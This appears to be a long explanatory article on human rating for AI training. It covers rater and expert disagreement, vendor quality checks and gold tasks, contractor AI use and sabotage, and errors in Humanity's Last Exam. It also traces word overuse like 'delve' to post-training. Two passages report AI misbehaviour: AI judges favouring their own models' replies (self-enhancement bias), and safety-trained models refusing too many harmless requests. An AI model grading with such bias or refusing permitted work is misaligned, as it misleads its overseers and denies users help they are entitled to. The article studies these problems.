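The profile barely helped the model predict individual raters' labels. With a prompt that asked the model to reason about the rater's background, balanced accuracy (which weights offensive and inoffensive labels equally) rose from 58.7% to 58.8%. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for everyone who had rated a text, the profiles cut the mean squared error by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

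They explain the contrast by splitting each judgement into three parts:

judgement = baseline for the text + shift for the rater's background + personal remainder.

Raters' characteristics, such as age or gender, can help predict how their group's average rating differs from that of other groups, but not how individuals differ from their own group's average, and these individual differences are much larger. Averaging the ratings of n people in a group divides the variance from individual differences by n and leaves the group difference intact, so even a small group difference becomes detectable in a large sample. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people who rated the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

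A lab that hires one conservative or one Muslim rater learns very little about what conservatives or Muslims think, and most disagreements between individual raters have little to do with politics or religion. But in a pool of thousands, the share of raters from each group can still skew the data.

### Do experts agree more?

Professionals can disagree even though they share training and standards. The largest body of evidence on this comes from OpenAI's HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote its rubrics. For 34 of the rubric criteria, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether particular replies met the criterion, and it published 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements.

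*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians judging whether a reply met a criterion split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, and the physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement. This gives a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of roughly 0.36. HealthBench's makers reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%. That range is lower than the 77.5% of cases that were unanimous, probably because their measure gives failed criteria as much weight as the more common passes.

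Hardly any of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the choice of criterion for 15.8%, while the other 82% depended on the particular case. Missing information was one cause. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. In the case of the dizzy father, whose other medicines nobody mentions, more information about him might reduce disagreement more than better science would.

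Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how many would have contradicted themselves, but many might have. In an earlier study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-examined one type of borderline breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

HealthBench is also a poor test of whether physicians share values, because the physicians were judging whether a reply met a criterion that somebody had already chosen. Two physicians could agree on every judgement in the dataset and still disagree about whether a reply should lose 3 points or 9 for recommending an unnecessary trip to the emergency department.

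For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users who showed signs of problems such as psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. The clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. OpenAI did not report what share of replies they approved of, which is needed to work out how much of the agreement could be due to chance. Agreement of 74% would mean a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48 if they approved of half the replies, but only 0.19 if they approved of 80%.

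*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then separately scored the same 360 replies from four models to invented users. They scored each reply on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. Their agreement, measured by ICC, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually regard anything under 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

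In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. Expert A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and rated it generously if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would drive people away before they sought help. Expert C thought a chatbot could not know enough about a user's culture and circumstances, so it had to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did that, and Expert C gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 for respecting boundaries. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A gave a 4.

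If one expert gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is a 3, which neither of them believed. The clearest example of experts disagreeing about values involves only three people, and it probably overstates the problem for preference comparisons. If one of the three, Expert C, is equally strict with two replies, that strictness cancels out when Expert C chooses the better one.

For lawyers, the closest equivalent is a study of the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners marked the same 15 essays using the same official marking rules and model answers. They agreed well on the ten essays where the rules covered the situation (alpha 0.75), but their agreement on the other five was worse than chance (alpha −0.34).

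Three examiners disagreed over how to mark candidates who reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but failed to cite the decisive section of the code. The marking rules don't cover that omission. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. All three knew the law and had written the exam questions themselves. They differed over how much a correct answer is worth without its proper legal basis, which is a judgement about what good legal work requires.

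The researchers then had 26 language models mark the essays. Of these, 22 gave marks close to those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. A lab that picks its AI judge by how well it agrees with a panel of experts will tend to get one that shares the majority's view. Only three essays raised the disputed point, so the result needs repeating on more such essays.

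Smaller studies point the same way. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) broke legal answers into separate points for lawyers to check, which improved their agreement on correctness by 11% but improved it less on more subjective qualities. In *BenGER* (2026), an AI judge's scores for German legal answers were closest to human reviewers' scores on dimensions with structured criteria and furthest on presentation. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user's view, although the margins of error were wide.

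Credentials seem to reduce disagreement about facts and about standards that a profession has written down, but they do much less on questions those standards don't cover. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject experts with non-experts who had labelled the same texts. The experts agreed 93% of the time on easy texts but only 60% on texts where language models disagreed. Agreement among the non-experts fell by a similar amount.

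Deep knowledge may even make people more tolerant of other answers. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), when researchers who knew a subject especially well reviewed cases in which an AI judge had contradicted them, they tended to treat its verdict as another reasonable opinion instead of adopting it. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement between experts should be studied, not just cleaned out of the data as a fault. This is sound advice for the psychiatrists' ratings, but less so for the case where a doctor overlooked when the father started his tablet.

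### Keeping the disagreement

The cheapest remedy is a soft label, which records how the raters split. If 62% of physicians prefer the cautious reply, a majority label says only that caution won, and training pushes the model's predicted probability p of that outcome towards 1. With a soft label, training minimises

−[0.62 log p + 0.38 log(1 − p)],

which is lowest when p = 0.62. Training a reward model on every individual vote has the same effect, so a lab that already pays several raters per item can do this at no extra cost.

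Distributional rewards can distinguish a reply that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half hate, which a single reward score can't do. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each reply a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. For a divisive reply, it might put half the probability on the top rating and half on the bottom one. The chance that one reply beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first reply's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's.

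The method was 2.9 to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks mainly test whether a model can identify the better reply, so they don't establish that its distributions match real divisions among raters. Reinforcement learning also requires a single score for each reply. If a lab averages the distribution, the divisive reply and the mediocre one get the same score again, while using a low percentile favours replies that few raters strongly dislike.

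A lab can also train a separate reward model for each group of raters and then combine the scores. Suppose 80% of physicians worry most about falls and 20% worry most about needless alarm, and two reward models score three possible replies to the father's family out of 10:

| Advice | Model of the 80% | Model of the 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Phone the prescriber today | 9 | 2 |
| Phone within two days | 7 | 6 |
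| Wait for the next appointment | 2 | 9 |

The same ratings can produce different winners, depending on how the lab combines them. If it weights the groups by size, "phone today" wins with 7.6 points. If it weights them equally, "phone within two days" wins with 6.5. That reply also wins under MaxMin, a rule that maximises the score from the least satisfied group. But if the lab decides that the smaller group knows more about elderly patients and gives it 80% of the weight, "wait for the next appointment" wins with 7.6.

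These methods all preserve the information that people disagree, but the main objection to them is that somebody still has to choose how much each group counts, which more ratings can't settle. Somebody also has to define the groups. Wang and colleagues found that the usual demographic categories explain little of the disagreement, and in Ali and colleagues' study, raters within the same group also disagreed, with alphas of only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity. The important division among the psychiatrists was between clinical philosophies, which vendors are unlikely to record when experts sign up.

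Giving each user the answer that people like them prefer would avoid some of these choices. That may suit questions of tone, but it makes less sense for the father, whose risk of falling doesn't depend on his family's politics. It would also require guessing individuals' preferences from their backgrounds, and Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit from doing that.

A lab still makes the choice if it leaves the data as it is. If it counts every rating equally, each group's weight is its share of the ratings, which depends on whom the vendor recruited and how many tasks each rater completed.

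## How do vendors check the work, and what do the checks miss?

A vendor's quality checks also affect how much influence each group has, because they determine which raters keep working and which ratings reach the lab. Some of the most detailed public accounts of these checks come from the vendors' customers. The chipmaker NVIDIA bought ratings from Scale AI for a series of public datasets called HelpSteer, and its researchers described how both companies checked the ratings.

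### One task, from recruitment to delivery

Vendors first screen the people who apply to write and rate answers. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how about 200 people in the United States qualified to work on its dataset. They took an English assessment and a training course, then rated 35 sample responses as a test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 raters, who needed a relevant degree to work on science questions and experience as a software engineer to work on programming questions.

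Expert projects often add a trial. Contributors to *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks, first sat an exam in their field. They then completed a sample task under the project's real instructions, and a senior colleague approved it, sent it back or rejected it. A physician who passes has shown that she knows medicine and can follow the instructions, but the vendor still knows little about her attitude to risk.

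Her first draft of the rubric then goes to a reviewer. In *ProfBench* (2025), Wang, Jung and colleagues had 38 professionals write 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, spending 10 to 20 hours on each. A reviewer had to approve the question, then the rubric, then the ratings before the writer could move on to the next stage. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, which the researchers take as a sign of high standards. The process also gives reviewers a lot of influence. If our physician deducts 3 points for an unnecessary trip to the emergency department and her reviewer thinks that too lenient, she will probably raise the penalty, and the finished rubric will look as if one expert had written it.

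Scale put the ratings for the first HelpSteer dataset through at least two human reviews and some automated checks. NVIDIA then ran its own checks before accepting the ratings.

A contractor whose work fails a check can lose her place. Business Insider found Scale spreadsheets, open to anyone with the link, that labelled individual contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". According to TechRepublic's summary of that report, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, other files listed people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". The ethics statement in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) lists ways for Scale's contractors to complain, including support staff, an anonymous hotline and specialists who review pay disputes. A physician who thinks a reviewer has misjudged the medical content of her work needs another physician to look at it, but the statement doesn't promise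 that.

### How filtering raises agreement

NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale, discarded about half of the ratings they collected for the second HelpSteer dataset. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues had at least three people rate each sample from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the sample. Samples had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth must have needed the extra two. The project kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Scale also removed ratings from people it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with the others. Finally, NVIDIA dropped samples on which the remaining raters were still more than 2 points apart.

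Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, rose at each step:

| Quality rated | At first | After improvements | After the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The first rise came partly from real improvements, since NVIDIA and Scale clarified the guidelines during the project, and partly from keeping only the most similar ratings. If five raters chose between two replies by flipping coins, at least three would always make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar ratings would produce perfect agreement. A five-point scale weakens this effect, and most HelpSteer2 samples never had five raters. But the final filter, which dropped samples with conflicting helpfulness ratings, raised agreement on helpfulness by 0.085 and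 agreement on verbosity by only 0.012.

Filtering can still improve a dataset. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two replies. The same base model trained on the first HelpSteer scored 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also contained better and more varied replies, so filtering probably explains only part of the gain.

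### Gold tasks

A vendor can't pay two people to review everything indefinitely, so it may also hide gold tasks, whose answers it already knows, in a rater's ordinary work. One such task might pair a reply telling a father to double his dose with a reply telling him to phone the prescriber. A rater who prefers the first reply either isn't reading the replies or shouldn't be rating medical answers.

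Gold tasks are weaker than they look when there are only a few of them. Someone who guesses on ten two-way comparisons can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 contain at least seven right answers, so a guesser passes a 7-out-of-10 test 17% of the time. Longer tests with the same 70% pass mark do better:

| Rater | Passes 7 of 10 | Passes 14 of 20 | Passes 35 of 50 |
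|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 17% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Is right 80% of the time | 88% | 91% | 97% |
| Is right 90% of the time | 99% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

The ten-item test also fails one in eight raters who are right 80% of the time, and a guesser who gets three attempts at it has a 43% chance of passing at least once. But a longer test delays the result. If one task in ten is a gold task, a guesser will have finished 90 ordinary tasks by the time the vendor has ten results, and 450 by the time it has fifty.

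Even so, a short test removes most of the guessers. If 100 of a vendor's 1,000 raters guess and the rest are right 90% of the time, about 906 raters will pass the ten-item test, and about 17 of them will be guessers. Random choices by so few people will hardly change a trained model.

### When the answer key is an opinion

All of this depends on the gold task having a right answer. If the task is to judge whether "phone today" is better than "mention it at the next appointment", the answer in the key is the opinion of whoever wrote it.

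In the earlier example, raters in group X prefer the cautious reply 70% of the time, and raters in group Y prefer it 30% of the time. Suppose a vendor gives everyone ten gold tasks of this kind, marks the cautious reply as correct on all of them, and requires seven right answers to pass. If everyone answers honestly, 65% of group X will pass, but only 1% of group Y will. Someone who guesses at random is about 16 times as likely to pass as an honest rater from group Y.

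About 325 people from group X and 5 from group Y would remain. Support for the cautious reply would rise from 50% to 69%, and a model trained with a typical drift penalty (β = 0.1) would give that reply more than 99.9% of the time. The vendor would have changed the model's behaviour while believing it had only removed careless workers.

A rater who can predict the reviewer's opinion can pass every check by giving that opinion, whatever she thinks herself. She can't tell which tasks are gold, so she has to do this on all of them. A vendor can therefore recruit evenly from both groups, keep every rater, and still collect ratings that reflect only group X's views.

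How much harm this does depends on how many of the gold tasks are matters of opinion. If only two of the ten are, and everyone gets 95% of the eight factual ones right, then 99% of group X and 97% of group Y will pass. A sensible vendor would choose clear-cut items, but vendors don't disclose what share of their gold tasks are really about tone or caution.

Removing people who often disagree with their colleagues, as Scale did for HelpSteer2, has the same weakness. It judges raters by whether they agree with each other, so it can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with unusual views. The researchers tolerated gaps of up to 2 points because they recognized that differences can come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences". Written reasons would help more. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and a reviewer who reads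 "falls are the main danger at 71" can see that the rater has thought about the case. But raters can also write whatever reason they expect the reviewer to like.

Some buyers select whole teams by a similar method. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), four professional teams competed for one kind of work and five for another, and the researchers hired the team that was most accurate in a pilot test for each. This method should find the best team for factual checks, but on questions of taste it would find the team that agreed most with the buyer.

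There is some evidence that vendors differ in how they train raters to judge. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters managed by Scale tended to call one reply clearly better, while those managed by another vendor, Translated, gave more hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may train raters, deliberately or not, to judge more strongly. But they also note that the Translated raters had older and probably easier questions, on which the replies may have differed less. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference data favours this second explanation, because its raters worked through Scale but gave similarly hedged verdicts on questions from the same older source.

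### AI-written work, spam and sabotage

Vendors ban raters from using AI because labs are paying for human judgement. If a rater asks a chatbot which reply is better, the lab receives data that reflects the chatbot's values but is labelled as human. If the chatbot is the lab's own, the lab is paying for data that confirms the values its model already has.

In September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor called using AI the surest way to be removed quickly and said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another, who admitted using AI for "a little boost", shared what appeared to be a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work.

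The reviewers who look for AI use must rely on their own judgment, because their instructions ban GPTZero and all other AI detectors as unreliable. The instructions tell them to judge the overall pattern of signs, such as repetitive words, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work, rather than a single clue. Reviewers must not tell the contractor what made them suspicious, because that would help cheats hide their AI use.

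This secrecy also makes it hard for an innocent person to respond. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers catch 80 of them but also wrongly suspect 5% of the honest ones. Then 45 of the 125 accusations, more than a third, would be false. A physician who naturally writes in tidy lists would be at particular risk, and might learn to write more loosely to avoid suspicion rather than to help patients.

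Mercor, which supplies some of these contractors, replied that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in systems to detect misuse and removes people as soon as it confirms a case. These claims are compatible with the instruction to avoid AI detectors if Mercor relies on other evidence, such as the software that tracks what contractors do on their computers.

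Cox's sources give an impression of how common AI use is, but no rate. In June 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33 to 46% of workers summarising medical abstracts for one Amazon Mechanical Turk task had used a language model. Chatbots do that task easily, and Mechanical Turk screens people much more lightly than an expert project does. In the more than three years since, chatbots have become far better, which makes them more tempting and harder to spot, but vendors have also added monitoring. The rate among today's experts could be higher or lower.

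Large-scale failures have happened even on projects sold as expert work. Scale ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" to train Google's AI. According to Scale's internal documents, which Inc. obtained and Futurism summarised, contributors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents called "spam", including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an article on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, says that Scale hired people en masse for its expert programmes without proper vetting. If so, better entrance tests would have kept much of the spam out. Scale evidently noticed the problem, since its own documents describe it, but it is unclear how much of the spam reached Google or affected a model.

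Sabotage is harder to catch than spam. A contractor who has worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. Someone who always picked the worst reply would fail a gold test at once. But if a rater who is normally right 90% of the time reverses her judgement on one task in five, she will still be right 74% of the time, and will pass a test that requires 7 correct answers out of 10 about three times in four.

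The same contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably right for comparisons. If 1% of raters always reversed their choice, a 62% vote for the cautious reply would fall to 61.8%. A rubric is more vulnerable, because often one expert writes it and there are no other raters to offset her errors. Her reviewer would probably notice an absurd criterion but might miss a subtly bad weight.

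### Wrong answers that passed expert review

Humanity's Last Exam is a rare chance to measure what expert review misses. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built this set of 2,500 difficult academic questions to test AI models. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship. The questions are not training data, and the contributors were mostly academics rather than hourly contractors. But Scale AI is a data vendor, and every question was supposed to have a single, verifiable answer, which should make errors easier to find than in a rubric.

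*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), a Nature paper by the benchmark's makers, describes how they screened its questions. Contributors first tried their questions on leading models and could submit only those that the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave feedback on each question, and organisers and reviewers approved the final set in a second round. However, reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines, and the makers didn't expect them to verify the full accuracy of each solution.

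In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used AI and human reviewers to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The Decoder adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

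The requirement that questions defeat the models probably raised the share with wrong answers. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will appear to fail, and the question will pass. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and the models never matched them, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Vendors that pay people to write "stumpers" run the same risk, unless someone works through each answer independently.

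The makers disputed FutureHouse's method more than its general finding. They had students from leading American universities solve samples of the questions, and estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the published answers overall. For a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the estimate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as wrong. The 25% figure is close to FutureHouse's result. The makers argued that a single reviewer often misses something, such as a decades-old paper that confirms the answer, and that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience. Scale AI also announced rewards for outsiders who reported serious errors.

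The most thorough recheck, *HLE-Verified* (2026), found more problems. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba combined expert review with repeated attempts by several AI models. They approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% that weren't approved unchanged did not necessarily have wrong answers, because some revisions fixed ambiguous wording or notation, and the team classed a question as uncertain whenever it lacked the expertise to settle it. But on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, eight leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revision, so many correct replies had been marked wrong under the old answer key.

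The estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things, but even the lowest leaves roughly one question in seven in dispute after two rounds of expert review. A similar error in training data would teach a model the wrong answer. Checks that miss a wrong fact about chemistry are even less likely to catch a rubric that deducts too little for frightening an elderly patient, since reviewers can't look up the right deduction in a published paper.

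### When AI grades the contractors

Human review is expensive, so vendors have good reason to automate it. Dzieza found that many already use AI to interview and evaluate applicants, but it is unclear how many also use it to grade finished work. An AI grader could check a physician's answer for missing criteria or flag a rating that differs from its own.

It may also mark her down for work that doesn't match its own preferences. In one form of this problem, which researchers call self-enhancement bias, a model overrates its own replies and those of models trained to write like it. Wang and colleagues measured a related bias in ProfBench by comparing AI judges with human experts on replies from three models. If a judge ticks 3 more criteria per 100 than the experts do for one model's replies, and 1 fewer for another's, its bias score is 4 points. When OpenAI's models reasoned for longer before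 judging, they generally agreed more with the experts but also became more biased, often in favour of replies from OpenAI's o3.

Bias can be much larger when one model writes both the grading criteria and the reference answers. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch-Bench, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both and then scored more than 97% of the maximum. It may have been the best model anyway, but the benchmark can't show by how much. ProfBench kept the bias across its three models to 1 percentage point or less by choosing judges carefully, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

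These experiments tested AI judges on replies written by other models. If the same bias applies to work by people, a physician who writes like the grading model would score better than one who writes in her own way. The vendor would also be rewarding contractors who secretly paste in that model's answers, which its rules forbid. A physician who wants to keep her job would learn to predict the grading model's scores instead of a reviewer's, and to match how much the model's answers hedge and how quickly they send people to a doctor.

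Zhai and colleagues used AI more safely in their recheck of Humanity's Last Exam. Several models tried each question up to eight times, and human experts reviewed the question when the models' answers clashed with the official one. This works well when a question has a factual answer. But when the dispute is about whether the father's family should phone today, a flag shows only that the physician and the model disagree, and the vendor still needs a person to decide whether she may disagree.

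## Which model behaviours have been traced to contractors' choices?

A physician's judgement can pass every check and still make no visible difference to the finished model. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its pretraining text, the engineers' settings and the instructions that a company adds to every conversation. Attributing a behaviour to contractors requires ruling out these other causes.

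The best way to prove that contractors' choices caused a behaviour is a controlled experiment. A lab could train two copies of one model on the same replies to the question from the dizzy father's family and to thousands of similar questions. Cautious physicians would rate the replies for one copy and relaxed physicians would rate them for the other, under the same guidelines and with the same training settings. If the copies then gave different advice, the choice of physicians caused the difference. The lab could also keep the same physicians and change one line of the guidelines to test that line's effect.

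Comparing a model with an earlier version that had no training on human feedback gives weaker evidence. Any difference must come from post-training, but besides ratings, post-training also includes example answers, safety work and practice with software tools.

The weakest evidence is a resemblance between instructions and behaviour. Raters may have instructions to mark down preaching, and the model's next version may preach less, but other changes by the company could explain the difference. Most leaked documents provide only this kind of evidence. Surge's ban on medical advice resembles the disclaimers that many chatbots have given, but nobody has linked it to a particular model. Nobody has measured whether Project Lily's rules against flattery changed ChatGPT, either.

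Ali and colleagues trained the same open models on different groups' ratings and got measurably different replies. This is the clearest controlled experiment on the effect of changing raters. No lab has published an equivalent for a chatbot it sells.

### Why chatbots "delve"

Word choice is the best-studied case. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts for words whose use had risen similarly. They excluded words with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron", and kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than scientists did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers, including "intricate", "underscores" and "realm". ChatGPT used these words far more often than news stories, Wikipedia or older scientific papers do, so the preference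 probably didn't come from pretraining.

The researchers then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one only pretrained and one also trained to chat. They scored how predictable a set of texts was to each version, with lower scores meaning more predictable. For the pretrained version, ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable than human ones (1.633 against 1.616). For the chat version, they were clearly more predictable (0.886 against 1.051). Post-training had evidently moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, but this comparison can't isolate the 21 words or separate the effect of ratings from that of example answers.

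A direct test of people's preferences was inconclusive. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts about the same paper, one of which contained several of the overused words. The 607 ratings left after exclusions slightly favoured the plainer abstracts, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.174). In half of the pairs, "delve" or a form of it appeared in the first sentence, and participants tended to reject those abstracts, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with AI. In the other pairs they slightly preferred the abstracts with the overused words, but that difference could also be chance. The method also forced ChatGPT to use words such as "surpasses" even when they didn't fit the paper's content, which probably made the writing worse.

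The follow-up study fixed several of these problems. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to two versions of Llama 3.2 and had each write a continuation. The base version had only been through pretraining, while Meta had trained the other, called Instruct, on preference comparisons among other things. The differences were very large:

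| Word | Uses per million, base | Uses per million, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and used 813 of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves. Juzek and Ward consider human preferences the most plausible cause, because nobody has shown that the other parts of Meta's post-training lead to word overuse. That is a reasonable guess, but example answers could also cause the overuse, since a model copies their wording.

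They therefore tested preferences again, with better materials. Instruct wrote hundreds of abstracts from each set of keywords, and the researchers picked 30 pairs of nearly equal length in which one abstract had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They removed abstracts with notorious words such as "delve". This time they recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. They excluded nearly half of the participants, including 158 who failed attention checks. In the 4,039 ratings that remained, people chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

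This small lead is less certain than the paper suggests. Its main test (p < 0.01) treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. The paper also reports a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between texts, and calls the result highly significant. But the reported figure tests whether the share is above zero, not whether it is above 50%, which is the relevant comparison. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the lead is 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

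If the preference is real, training could amplify it. With the two formulas from the earlier example and β = 0.1, a 52.4% majority multiplies the odds of the favoured abstract by 2.6. However, Instruct used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base version did, and the 52.4% applies to abstracts containing a whole set of such words. Raters' preferences could explain an increase that large only if the drift penalty was much weaker, or if something else in post-training also made the word more frequent. At β = 0.01, the low end of the typical range, a 52.4% majority would be more than enough.

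"Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, but when the favoured abstract contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the data. They suspect that the word stood out to participants, as "delve" seems to have done. If working raters react the same way, a word's popularity may eventually make them less likely to choose text that contains it. Word use has changed somewhat between OpenAI's models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o-mini used "delves" 23 times per million words, down from 183 for ChatGPT-3.5, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049.

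### The African English theory

A popular explanation for why chatbots use words like "delve" is that the people who rated their responses speak African English. In an April 2024 Guardian column, Alex Hern suggested that "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American business English, and that outsourced workers passed it on to the models.

Juzek and Ward checked the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which collects texts from many countries, and found no variety of English in which they were especially common. This is only slight evidence against the theory, because most of the national collections hold about a million words and "delve" appears roughly once or twice per million words in ordinary text. One country's collection might contain it twice and another's four times by chance, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

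The preference experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Almost all its participants were African, and no British or American group judged the same pairs, so British or American raters might like the words just as much. Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. One is age, since raters tend to be young and nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The other is haste. A rater skimming an unfamiliar subject may take "intricate" as a sign of quality, and GlobalLogic's hurried raters in the United States would have as much reason to do so as raters in Lagos.

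Dialect also does not easily explain why "delves" faded while "underscores" surged, unless OpenAI changed its raters between the two models. A better test would have people in Nigeria, India and the United States rate the same pairs, with a timer for half of each group. Until someone runs it, it is plausible that human ratings contributed to these habits, but mostly conjecture that African English did.

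### Refusals and safety style

In OpenAI's 2024 paper on Rule-Based Rewards, Tong Mu and colleagues report that some safety raters had incomplete instructions. When ranking replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, these raters favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which is little use to people in other countries. The researchers also warn that without precise instructions, raters fall back on their own views, and that the resulting data can make a model too cautious or too judgmental. Fixing the data requires paying people to rate it again.

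This could have happened without anyone being careless. An American would see a reply with a hotline number as more caring than one without, and so would other American raters. Their high agreement would have made the mistake look like good data, and a gold task written in the same office might have confirmed it.

OpenAI replaced much of this rating with written rules. Its researchers broke the desired behaviour into short yes-or-no questions that a language model can answer, such as whether a refusal contains a brief apology or judges the user. A formula turns the answers into a score, which OpenAI adds to the reward model's score during training. When the policy changes, staff can edit a rule without buying new ratings. In OpenAI's tests, a model trained this way scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals. A model trained on human safety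 ratings scored 91.7, mainly because it refused too many harmless requests.

OpenAI came close to a controlled comparison by testing the two kinds of safety data in otherwise similar training. But it changed the whole method at once, so the result can't show how many of the needless refusals better instructions would have prevented. The hotline example is evidence only about ratings, since the paper doesn't show whether it affected a released product.

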